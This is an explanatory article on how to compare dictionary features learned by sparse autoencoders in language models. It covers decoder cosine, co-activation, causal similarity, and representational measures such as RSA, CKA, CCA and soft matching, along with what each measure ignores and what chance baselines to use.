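# Similarity measures for learned features in neural networks: how to choose one and what each hides

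## What dictionary features are and how two can be alike

A similarity measure for learned features is a number that shows how alike two features of a neural network are. Researchers find these features by training a second, simpler network, most often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the first network's internal activity into thousands or millions of parts. Each part is called a feature, and the full set is called a dictionary. A feature is active on some inputs and zero on the rest, and many features match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal wording. Two features can be alike in at least three ways. They may push the model's activity in the same direction, be active on the same inputs, or change the model's output in the same way. A pair can match perfectly in one of these ways and have nothing in common in the others.

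### Activations and superposition

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector that matters most belongs to the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the blocks below have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention blocks move information between tokens, and MLP blocks transform it at each token separately. Since the contributions add up, it makes sense to ask what a given activation is a sum of.

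Neurons, the individual numbers in the activation vector, make poor features because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than its activation vector has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap (Elhage and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). A concept here is any unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it.

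Superposition can be illustrated with three concepts in two dimensions, represented by three arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only concept 1 is present, projecting the activation onto the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero, as the ReLU function does, leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If concepts 1 and 2 are present together, each comes out at 0.5 instead of 1. This error is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that sparsity keeps it tolerable, because concepts that are each rarely present also rarely collide. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that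 neurons with several meanings can also arise without it.

### The sparse autoencoder

Write a(x) for the activation vector at a chosen place in the model on input x, where x is a token in its context. A sparse autoencoder approximates that vector as a sum:

a(x) ≈ b + h_1(x) d_1 + h_2(x) d_2 + … + h_m(x) d_m

Here h_j(x) is the nonnegative firing strength of feature j, and the feature "fires" when h_j(x) is above zero. The vector d_j is the feature's decoder direction, which has as many entries as a(x) and is the same for every input. The constant vector b is an offset. The dictionary usually has several times more features than a(x) has dimensions, but on any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) treats the pair (h_j, d_j) as the unit and the product h_j(x) d_j as its contribution. A comparison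 of two features can therefore use the directions alone, the strengths alone, or how the products affect the model's later computation.

The network's encoder computes the strengths by multiplying a(x) by a learned matrix, adding a bias and applying a rule that sets most results to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to reconstruct a(x). Training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction while keeping the number or total strength of active features low. Variants differ mainly in how they enforce this sparsity. The usual objective has no term for a feature's meaning to humans or its effect on the model's output, so Bricken and colleagues could later use the effects on output as an independent check on the learned features.

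Researchers normally fix every decoder direction at length 1. Doubling the direction d_j and halving the strength h_j leaves their product unchanged, so without a fixed length, training could lower a penalty on strengths by lengthening the directions, with no gain in sparsity.

Terms vary in this literature. Suvorikova et al. and Shi et al. call the learned unit a "latent" and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself represents, because a good match between the two has to be established, not assumed. More commonly, researchers call the learned unit a "feature" and use "concept" for what it may stand for.

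Features need separate encoder weights because using d_j both to detect a feature and to rebuild the activation causes errors when directions overlap. Take d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.8. An activation that contains only feature 1, at strength 1, projects onto d_2 at 0.8, so feature 2 would fire strongly when it should be inactive. The encoder vectors (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) remove the error, since each gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. These vectors are 143 degrees apart, compared with 37 degrees for the decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues describe a milder version of this among features for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Those features have similar decoder directions but encoder vectors that are further apart, which helps to keep one kind of string from triggering the feature for another.

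Whether a feature fires depends on its bias or threshold as well as its encoder vector. In the "TopK" variant, it also depends on the other features, because only the k strongest features on each input fire. In a transcoder, a related method that predicts a block's output from its input, the encoder vector and the decoder direction belong to different spaces. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore describes each feature twice, by the input words its encoder vector aligns with and by the output words its decoder direction promotes.

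### Splitting and absorption

The people who train a dictionary choose its size, which affects how finely it divides a concept. In feature splitting, several features divide one concept between them, each firing on part of its inputs. A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes "starts with L" splitting into a feature for lower-case l and another for capital L. This kind of split does little harm, because both halves are easy to recognise. It is less clear whether a split matches a distinction the model uses. Shi and colleagues note that a finer division can improve the training score without uncovering anything new.

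Feature absorption is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues coined the term for a general feature that fails to fire on some inputs where it should, because a more specific feature already includes its direction there. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. On most S-words the activation contains s, and on "short" it contains s + t. If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, both fire on "short", with a total strength of 2. But the "short" feature can instead point along s + t, with the "starts with S" feature staying at zero on that word. Scaled to length 1, the combined direction needs a strength of only √2, about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower, so training favours this dictionary, even though its "starts with S" feature misses "short".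 *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a feature for numerical quantities stops firing on dates and percentages once narrower features for those exist.

Absorption makes features harder to compare. After absorption, the "starts with S" and "short" features never fire together, even though the word "short" starts with S. Their decoder directions still have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

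### Ablation and steering

To find out what a feature does, researchers intervene on the model. In ablation, they remove the feature's contribution by replacing a(x) with a(x) − h_j(x) d_j, then run the remaining layers and record the change in the output, usually in the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. Chanin and colleagues describe the removal as setting the feature's strength to zero. They also add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the autoencoder does not itself change the output.

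Steering instead adds α d_j to a(x), where the experimenter picks the multiplier α. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses the same α on every input rather than clamping the feature's strength to a fixed value, because clamping can raise the feature where it is weak and lower it where it is strong.

Ablation uses both h_j and d_j, so it does nothing on inputs where the feature is inactive. Steering uses only d_j, so it can be applied to any input, even one where the feature would never fire. The effect of either intervention also depends on the rest of the activation because later layers are nonlinear, so adding the same vector can make different words more likely in different contexts.

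### Four invented features

Imagine a dictionary containing the following four features. The letters u, v and w stand for three directions at right angles to one another.

| Feature | Fires on | Writes | Makes likelier as next words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dollar amounts in news reports | u | "million", "billion" |
| B | dollar amounts in contracts | u | "payable", "per" |
| C | legal boilerplate, including the clauses that contain B's amounts | v | "hereto", "thereof" |
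| D | euro amounts in news reports | w | "million", "billion" |

A and B come from a single "dollar amounts" feature that split. They write the same direction, u, but make different words more likely, because later layers combine u with the rest of the activation, which differs between a contract and a news report. D writes a different direction from A but makes the same words more likely, because later layers can turn two different directions into the same change in output.

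A and B are the closest pair by decoder cosine, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions. They score 1, and every other pair scores 0. B and C are closest by co-activation, which is any statistic of how often or how strongly two features fire on the same inputs. C fires on every token where B does, and no other pair ever fires on the same token. A and D are closest by causal similarity, which compares the average change in next-word scores when each feature is ablated wherever it fires. Removing either A or D lowers the scores for "million" and "billion".

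That last result depends on how the effects are averaged. Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity by multiplying the two features' effects on each token before taking the mean. On that definition A and D score 0, because on any given token at least one of them is inactive, so removing it has no effect. Only B and C can have a nonzero score. Under steering, A and B are the similar pair. Their directions are the same vector, so adding either one to the same activation with the same α gives the same output. Which of the three pairs counts as causally similar therefore depends on the intervention and on when the experimenter takes the average.

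### Why people need a measure

Some people compare features to find duplicates, since a dictionary can spend several features on one concept. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for pairs with nearly the same decoder direction and using co-activation as further evidence. Co-activation matters because B looks like a duplicate of A by direction alone, but deleting B would leave the dictionary with no feature for dollar amounts in contracts. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) warns that unnoticed duplicates can inflate the apparent agreement between two training runs.

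Grouping features by topic requires a looser kind of similarity. B and C are both legal features, even though they stand for different concepts. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) count two features as co-occurring if both fire within the same block of 256 tokens, then compare the resulting groups with groups based on decoder cosine. The block length affects which features count as co-occurring. A and D never fire on the same token, but both could easily fire in a news report on a transatlantic merger.

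A third use is matching features across dictionaries. Two autoencoders that start from different random weights, or have different numbers of features, produce different lists of features, so checking whether a feature recurs requires finding its counterpart. Feature directions can be compared directly only if both dictionaries describe the same place in the same model. Bricken and colleagues compared features from two separately trained transformers, so they instead represented each feature by its strengths on a fixed set of text, or by the output words it promotes. Splitting and absorption complicate the search because one feature's counterpart may be several features. Suvorikova and colleagues use a method that can spread one feature's weight over many.

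Tracing features through layers means matching them across dictionaries, with the added difficulty that the model may keep, alter or overwrite what a feature wrote between layers. A feature's direction can therefore change even when its concept does not. Some researchers pair each feature with the one in the next dictionary whose decoder direction is nearest, or solve for the best one-to-one assignment. Others avoid matching by training a crosscoder, a single dictionary whose features span several layers.

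The last job is predicting the side effects of steering. Duan separates two kinds: the effect may vary between contexts, and it may disturb features that the experimenter meant to leave alone. Testing for both means running the intervention on many inputs for every candidate feature, so Duan asks whether statistics gathered beforehand can predict them. Some success is plausible because, for a small push, the change in a later feature is roughly α times the dot product of d_j with the direction to which that later feature is most sensitive. A direction that overlaps with many of these sensitive directions will change many features at once. This may be predictable from how many other decoder directions are similar to it, or from how many other features often fire alongside the steered feature. The invented dictionary gives an example of variation between contexts. Adding A's direction while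 the model is drafting a contract will produce "payable" and "per", which A's news examples give no reason to expect.

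## Deciding which differences the measure should ignore

Every similarity measure ignores some differences, so choosing a measure means deciding which ones to ignore. A measure's invariances are the changes that don't affect its score. For example, reordering a dictionary's features should not change how similar it is to another dictionary. In the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) recommend a measure whose invariances are exactly the changes its user considers unimportant. A measure with too few invariances gives equivalent networks a low score, while one with too many gives different networks a high score.

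Neuroscientists faced this choice before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model, because they wanted to compare brains with computer models and did not know which neuron should correspond to which model unit. Much of what they worked out, and much of what they still disagree about, also applies to learned features.

### A table of inputs by units

Suppose a researcher runs n inputs through a network and records the responses of p units, which may be neurons or dictionary features, in a table X with n rows and p columns. For a dictionary, the entry in row i and column j is how strongly feature j fires on input i. Each row holds every unit's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs, which neuroscientists call the unit's tuning.

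Co-activation compares columns. In the invented dictionary of dollar amounts and legal wording, the columns for B and C overlap, but those for A and D do not. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) start from the rows. They measure how alike two inputs are across all the units, then check whether the same inputs are alike in a second network.

Testing a model against brain recordings normally requires matching the model's units to the recording channels, which may be single cells or the small blocks of tissue in a brain scan. Starting from rows avoids this problem, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) set out to solve in *Representational similarity analysis*. If both systems receive the same inputs, a researcher can compute a table of distances between those inputs for each system. The two tables have the same rows and columns however many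 units each system has, so the researcher can compare them entry by entry.

### Six scores

Let Y be a second table with the same n inputs and q units. Assume the researcher has subtracted each column's mean, so adding a constant to a unit makes no difference. Let ‖X‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X. XᵀY is the p-by-q table of dot products between the columns of X and those of Y.

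RSA takes the distance between every pair of inputs in each system and correlates the two lists:

D_X(i, k) = ‖row i of X − row k of X‖

RSA(X, Y) = correlation of D_X(i, k) with D_Y(i, k) over all pairs of inputs

Researchers traditionally use a rank correlation, and they can choose among several distances. The MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, describes a version in which the distance is 1 minus the correlation between two rows. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, start from the ordinary Euclidean distance in the formula above. The choice of distance affects which differences the measure ignores. Rotating the responses preserves Euclidean distances but can change correlation distances, because correlating two rows involves subtracting each row's average over the units, and that average depends on the axes.

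Linear CKA came into use for neural networks through Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It replaces distances between inputs with dot products between inputs, and divides by the size of each table:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The formula for CKA contains dot products between units, although the idea was to compare inputs. Kornblith and colleagues explain that multiplying the two tables of input similarities entry by entry and adding up the results gives ‖XᵀY‖², the sum of squared dot products between every unit of X and every unit of Y. CKA therefore totals co-activation over all pairs of units without recording which pairs contributed.

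Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the correlations are ρ_1 to ρ_r, where r is the smaller of p and q, a common score is their mean:

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ_1 + … + ρ_r) / r

Linear regression predicts each unit of X from all the units of Y and reports the share of variance explained:

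R²(X from Y) = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Predicting Y from X generally gives a different R² than predicting X from Y. If Y contains everything in X and more, R² is 1 when predicting X from Y and lower when predicting Y from X.

Procrustes distance allows only a rotation or reflection Q, and measures what is left over after the best one:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖, where QᵀQ is the identity

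If the two networks have different numbers of units, the researcher can add columns of zeros to the smaller table. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method. The researcher chooses a set of allowed transformations, finds the one that brings Y closest to X, and reports the remaining distance. Allowing only reorderings of the units gives a strict one-to-one matching, and allowing all rotations gives Procrustes. If both tables are first whitened, so that their columns are uncorrelated and have equal variance, allowing rotations gives a distance based on CCA.

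Soft matching, from Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extends the one-to-one matching to networks of different sizes. Each unit of X has a weight of 1/p to share out among the units of Y, and each unit of Y must receive 1/q in total. If P_ij is the weight that unit i of X gives to unit j of Y, the distance is

d(X, Y) = √(min over P of Σ P_ij ‖X_i − Y_j‖²)

where X_i and Y_j are columns. When p equals q, an optimal plan pairs the units off one to one. A related score replaces the squared distance with the correlation between the two columns and maximises the sum.

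| Measure | Reordering the units | Rotation | One scale factor for all units | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, with Euclidean distances | ignores | ignores | ignores | counts |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | ignores | counts |
| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| Regression of X on Y | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores in Y, counts in X |
| Procrustes distance | ignores | ignores | ignores if both tables first have length 1 | counts |
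| Soft matching distance | ignores | counts | ignores if both tables first have length 1 | counts |
| Soft matching correlation | ignores | counts | ignores | counts |

"Rotation" in the table includes reflection. Reordering the units is a special case of rotation, which is a special case of an invertible linear map.

Comparing dictionaries also requires deciding whether to ignore a separate scale factor for each unit. A feature's scale is partly a convention, set by fixing its decoder direction at length 1. The soft matching correlation ignores these factors, but CKA does not. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores both rotations and separate scale factors must ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map consists of a rotation, a rescaling along each axis and another rotation.

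Williams and colleagues also want a distance to obey the triangle inequality, which means that if X and Y are both close to Z, they cannot be far from each other. Clustering methods often rely on this. RSA, CKA and CCA in their usual forms do not guarantee it, but taking the inverse cosine of the mean canonical correlation gives a CCA distance that does. Khosla and Williams show that pairing each unit with its most similar partner can violate the inequality. In their example, two networks have three units each and nothing in common, and a third network contains all six units. Both small networks score 1 against the large one and 0 against each other. Soft matching gives each small network 0.5 against the large one. Pairing by best match would also make a very large dictionary look similar to almost any small one.

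### A rotation that changes every unit

In this example, two units receive four inputs. Unit 1 responds weakly to input 1 and strongly to input 3, unit 2 does the same for inputs 2 and 4, and neither responds to anything else. We then rotate the four responses by 45 degrees.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
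| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |

The rotation leaves all six distances between inputs unchanged. For example, inputs 1 and 2 are still 1.41 apart, and inputs 1 and 3 are still 1 apart. RSA with Euclidean distances is therefore 1. CKA, CCA and regression also give 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0. Yet each new unit responds to every input. Rotated unit 1 gives the difference between the two old units and rotated unit 2 gives their sum, both divided by √2, so a person would label the new units differently from the old ones.

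The soft matching correlation falls to 0.63. Each old unit has an absolute correlation of 0.95 with rotated unit 1 and 0.30 with rotated unit 2, but only one old unit can be paired with rotated unit 1.

CKA misses the change because it adds up the squared dot products over all pairs of units. After centring, these are 7.56, 5.06, 5.06 and 7.56 between the original units and themselves, and 12.5, 0.125, 12.5 and 0.125 between the original units and the rotated ones. Both sets add up to 25.25.

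Stretching one axis so that unit 2 responds ten times as strongly, with unit 1 unchanged, lowers CKA to 0.92 but leaves CCA and the soft matching correlation at 1.

Training a sparse autoencoder depends on the difference that a rotation-invariant score ignores. In the example, the strengths add up to 6 before the rotation and 8.49 after it, counting negative values as positive, so a penalty on total strength favours the original axes. A dictionary adds this choice of axes to the raw activations. A CKA of 1 between two dictionaries' tables of firing strengths means that both make the same inputs similar to the same degree, but the dictionaries may have no features in common. Klabunde and colleagues similarly argue that it doesn't make sense to call two rotated versions of a word embedding equivalent when its axes have meanings, such as a range from "bright" to "dark".

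### Should a rotation count?

The case for ignoring rotations starts with the next layer of the network, which multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, doesn't change the product or anything computed from it. Kornblith and colleagues report that Raghu and colleagues concluded from this that a measure should ignore every invertible linear map, not only rotations.

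Kornblith and colleagues accept the argument only for rotations. They object that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same score to all layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs and whose responses to those inputs are linearly independent. CCA may therefore be unable to tell one dictionary of 16,000 features from another on 10,000 tokens of text. They also argue that stretching some directions of the activations changes what a network learns, because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most. Rotating the activations does not change what it learns if the starting weights favour no direction. Finally, they found that networks trained from different starting weights share their largest directions of variation, which CCA weights no more heavily than tiny ones.

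Kriegeskorte and Wei argue that if the noise in a neural population is the same in every direction and does not depend on the stimulus, the distances between responses determine how well any decoder that can apply a linear transformation could tell two stimuli apart. A rotation preserves these distances, so it removes no information. They also note that tuning determines the distances, but many different sets of tuning curves produce the same ones. The distances therefore do not show whether a few selective neurons carry a distinction or many neurons share it.

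That omission matters to Khosla and Williams because the tuning of single units may be part of what needs explaining. They reply to the argument about weights by pointing to the nonlinearity. A ReLU sets negative values to zero separately on each axis, so rotating the axes changes its output. In the four-input example, applying a ReLU to the rotated codes changes input 2's code from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), and its distance from input 1 falls from 1.41 to 0.71.

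Their first demonstration uses AlexNet, an image classifier. Many of the 64 filters in its first layer detect edges at a particular angle. After a random rotation hardly any recognisable edge detectors remain, but CKA, CCA and Procrustes all give the original and rotated versions a perfect score. To test deeper layers, they took pairs of trained image networks, rotated one network's responses by increasing amounts, and recomputed the soft matching correlation at each step. The score fell steadily, whereas it would have stayed the same on average if the axes were arbitrary. This happened for networks with different starting weights, for two different designs (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different image collections.

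The experiment shows that trained networks agree on their axes more than chance would produce. It does not show that most units have a counterpart, and Khosla and Williams themselves say that most hidden units have no recognisable meaning. Their comparison with brain scans is harder to interpret. Regression ranked four image networks much the same for three visual pathways in the brain. Soft matching favoured the pathway that neuroscientists associate with object recognition, and within it favoured convolutional networks over transformers. Matching expectations in this way does not show that the measure is correct. Each unit of a brain scan also averages over many neurons, so the scan's axes depend partly on the scanner.

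The opposite objection is that ignoring rotations is not enough. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four neurons that encode an angle, with preferred angles 90 degrees apart. The test inputs are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the neurons prefer exactly those angles, each input activates one neuron, and the dot product between the responses to any two different inputs is 0. If all the preferred angles shift by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally, and the dot product for neighbouring inputs rises to 0.5. A linear readout recovers the angle perfectly in both cases. Because the dot products differ, no rotation or reflection of the responses can turn one code into the other. RSA and CKA can therefore count a difference that has no effect on the task. The two codes are equivalent only for tasks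 in which no angle is special. A similar problem could arise if two dictionaries divide the days of the year into seasons at different dates.

It is reasonable to ignore rotation when comparing raw activations and to count it when comparing dictionary features, so each side of the dispute over rotation is mostly right about one of these cases. Later blocks of a transformer read the residual stream through weight matrices, which can largely absorb a rotation, so there is little reason to treat the stream's individual neurons as special. A dictionary, however, computes firing strengths with a rule that acts on each feature separately, and people read, ablate and steer those features one at a time.

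Comparing features by their effects on the model's output doesn't require deciding which differences to ignore, because each entry in the list of next-word scores belongs to a fixed word. Klabunde and colleagues warn against comparing outputs with a measure that ignores reordering. Such a measure would give a perfect match to two classifiers that were certain of different answers.

### Similarity relative to a reader

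Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, replace the question of which changes to ignore with the question of what a given reader could extract. They rely on an existing quantity, usable information. Fix a family V of predictors, for instance all linear ones. Let H_V(T) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach on a target T without seeing the representation Z, and H_V(T | Z) the lowest loss when it does see Z. Then

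usable information = H_V(T) − H_V(T | Z)

Two representations are functionally similar for a target if neither adds usable information about the target to the other. Whether they are similar depends on V, the set of allowed readers. In the four-input example, a reader limited to unit 1 cannot distinguish input 2 from input 4 in the original code, because unit 1 is 0 for both, but it can after the rotation. A reader that can combine the units linearly gets the same information from both codes. People who inspect a dictionary one feature at a time are closer to the limited reader, while a model's next layer is closer to the linear one.

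Almudévar and Ortega's practical test is stitching. A researcher trains a small map from the first network's activations to the second's, feeds the result into the rest of the second network, and divides the resulting accuracy by the second network's own accuracy. Almudévar and Ortega show that training this map to lower the prediction loss amounts to minimising the usable information that the second representation has and the first lacks. They stitch in both directions and take the lower score, because a layer's input always stitches into its output, with the layer itself as the map, but the reverse can fail when the layer discards information.

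They also prove that if two representations are functionally similar for a detailed task, they are functionally similar for any coarser task whose answers follow from the detailed ones. Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task possible, so two representations that contain the same information about the input are functionally similar for every task that the input determines. Functional similarity for one task does not imply that the representations contain the same information, because two networks can do equally well on a task while discarding different irrelevant details. The theorem requires exactly equal information, and a CKA of 0.9 does not meet that condition. Almudévar and Ortega find empirically that CKA, RSA and Procrustes scores behave as estimates of usable information for particular kinds of reader.

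### Which high scores imply which others

If the units of two networks match exactly, one to one, then the Procrustes distance is 0 and CKA, CCA and regression all give 1. If CKA is 1, a rotation and a single scale factor turn one table into the other, so regression also gives 1. Neither converse is true, because the 45-degree rotation gives a CKA of 1 even though the units don't match, and the stretched axis gives a regression score of 1 but a CKA below 1.

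Real scores fall short of 1, but Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that a linear CKA close to 1 still guarantees a small Procrustes error, after one overall rescaling, and therefore a good regression. The guarantee is loose because, in general, the bound on the Procrustes error shrinks only with the fourth root of 1 − CKA. Raising CKA from 0.99 to 0.9999 therefore lowers the bound by a factor of about three.

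A high regression score guarantees nothing about CKA, and their counterexample applies directly to dictionaries with duplicates. Take two uncorrelated units with equal variance. Network A has M copies of the first and one copy of the second, and network B has one copy of the first and M copies of the second. Each network predicts the other perfectly, but

CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

CKA is 0.20 with ten copies and 0.02 with a hundred. Soft matching also scores low. With ten copies, only two of the eleven units in each network have a true match, and the correlation score is 0.18. Someone who regards duplicates as unimportant has to merge them before using either measure. Yamins and Nayebi similarly propose keeping one copy of each distinct axis.

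Yamins and Nayebi's main theorem gives conditions under which agreement up to a linear map forces individual units to match. A ReLU puts a bend in the network's response where its input crosses zero, and an invertible linear map cannot remove a bend. If two networks agree up to a linear map at two successive layers, measured before each layer's ReLU, the bends must fall in the same places, so the units that produce them must correspond. At least m/d of the units match, where d is the width of the layer and m is the fewest units any network of that design needs there to do the task equally well. For example, if a task needs at least 600 units in a layer of 1,000, at least 60 per cent of the layer's units match. They conclude that for compact networks trained on hard tasks, the search for the right measure is "a bit moot".

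That conclusion does not extend to dictionaries. Nobody has measured m for a large network, and the scores agree only moderately in practice. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison across many models in which regression correlated at 0.73 with RSA and 0.67 with CKA, while RSA and CKA correlated at 0.64. They attribute such gaps either to duplicated and rescaled units or to uneven sampling of neurons. More importantly, the theorem covers the hidden units inside a transformer's MLP blocks, with a counterpart for attention, but not the axes of the residual stream, where many researchers train their dictionaries. It also assumes that the units are necessary for the task and do not repeat one another, whereas dictionaries often contain duplicates and split features. Two dictionaries could give very similar results for which inputs are alike and still divide the activations into different features,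 so checking whether the features match requires comparing them one by one.

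## Comparing decoder directions

Decoder cosine is the usual first measure for comparing features one by one. It needs only the dictionary's weights, so a researcher can compute it without running the model on any text. If d_i and d_j are two features' decoder directions, then

cos(i, j) = (d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖)

The cosine similarity of two decoder directions is their dot product after both are scaled to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. To find a feature's counterpart in a second dictionary for the same activations, a researcher picks the decoder direction in that dictionary with the largest cosine similarity to the feature's own, and counts the two features as a match if that similarity exceeds a threshold.

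The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the cosine's sign. A feature's firing strength is never negative, so a feature that writes −d always counteracts one that writes d. A search for duplicates should therefore use the signed cosine. The absolute value is better for measuring how much two features interfere, since interference can be positive or negative, but it can mislead about how similar two concepts are. Suppose the days of the week are represented, in order, by seven directions evenly spaced around a circle. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and days three apart have one of −0.90, so taking absolute values would make Monday appear more similar to Thursday than to Tuesday.

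### What chance would produce

Cosines between random directions in d dimensions average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the language models GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304, the standard deviations are about 0.036 and 0.021.

The cosine of a best match needs a higher threshold than that of a pair chosen in advance, because it is the largest of many. The largest of m random cosines in d dimensions is usually a little below √(2 ln m / d), which is 0.16 for 32,768 features in 768 dimensions. A cosine of 0.15 is four standard deviations above the average for random pairs, so it would be surprising for two features chosen in advance but unremarkable for a best match. Among all 537 million pairs in a dictionary of that size, the largest cosine would be just over 0.2 by chance.

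These figures assume that the directions spread evenly through the space, and in real dictionaries they do not. Decoder directions vary much more along some axes than others. Let λ_1 to λ_d be the shares of the directions' total squared length that lie along each principal axis, so that they add up to 1. The typical size of the cosine between two features drawn at random is then

√(λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_d²)

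If the directions are spread evenly over all d dimensions, the typical size of the cosine between two of them is 1/√d, or about 0.036 for d = 768. If they filled only 100 of the 768 dimensions, it would be 0.1, almost three times as large. A component that all the directions share also raises the scores. If the average of all the unit-length directions has length 0.3, the average cosine is 0.09 instead of 0.

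A baseline therefore has to come from the dictionary itself. For a single pair, the researcher can compare its cosine with those of many random pairs from the same dictionary. For a best match, one option is to generate artificial directions with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, scale them to length 1, and find each one's best match in the real dictionary. If a real feature's best-match cosine is no higher than those of the artificial directions, the comparison gives no evidence that the feature has a counterpart.

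### How high a cosine makes a match

Two directions can be more similar than chance without either being a substitute for the other. Suppose feature i fires at strength h and so contributes h d_i to the reconstruction. A feature whose direction has a cosine of c with d_i comes closest to that contribution by firing at strength ch, which leaves an error of length h√(1 − c²).

| Cosine | Angle | Share of squared length reproduced | Length of the error, relative to the contribution |
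|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73° | 9% | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 66° | 16% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 98% | 0.14 |

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, chose their thresholds using reconstruction error. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and recorded whether the smaller dictionary's error rose or fell. A feature with new information should lower the error, while one that repeats an existing feature should raise it by adding the same contribution twice. In GPT-2 small, features tended to lower the error if their highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. In Gemma 2 2B, the dividing line was about 0.4. This difference shows that a threshold chosen for one model can be badly wrong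 for another. Both thresholds are about 19 standard deviations above chance for their model's number of dimensions, though that may be a coincidence.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a common threshold for counting two features as duplicates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, took it from an earlier benchmark and repeated their main analysis of duplicates at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 is a loose definition of a duplicate, because two features that barely meet it share only about half of their squared length, as the table shows.

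Leask and colleagues preferred decoder cosine to comparing firing strengths because it takes less computation and captures a feature's effect on the reconstruction. They also checked how well it predicts the measure Bricken and colleagues had used, the cosine between two features' lists of firing strengths. For dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, decoder cosine accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in that measure (R² = 0.87) among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5. One pair with a decoder cosine of 0.99 fired strongly on the same inputs and promoted similar next words.

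That result covers only pairs above 0.5, and nearly all pairs fall below that threshold. A cosine of 0.3 could belong to two features that often fire together or to two that never do. It may also be the highest cosine found for a feature with no real counterpart. The larger GPT-2 dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller dictionary had cosines of about 0.3. This is eight standard deviations above the average for random directions, yet the smaller dictionary had nothing that could serve the same function. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher on inputs where the feature fired than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues saw a similar pattern on average across all 657 features with no close match.

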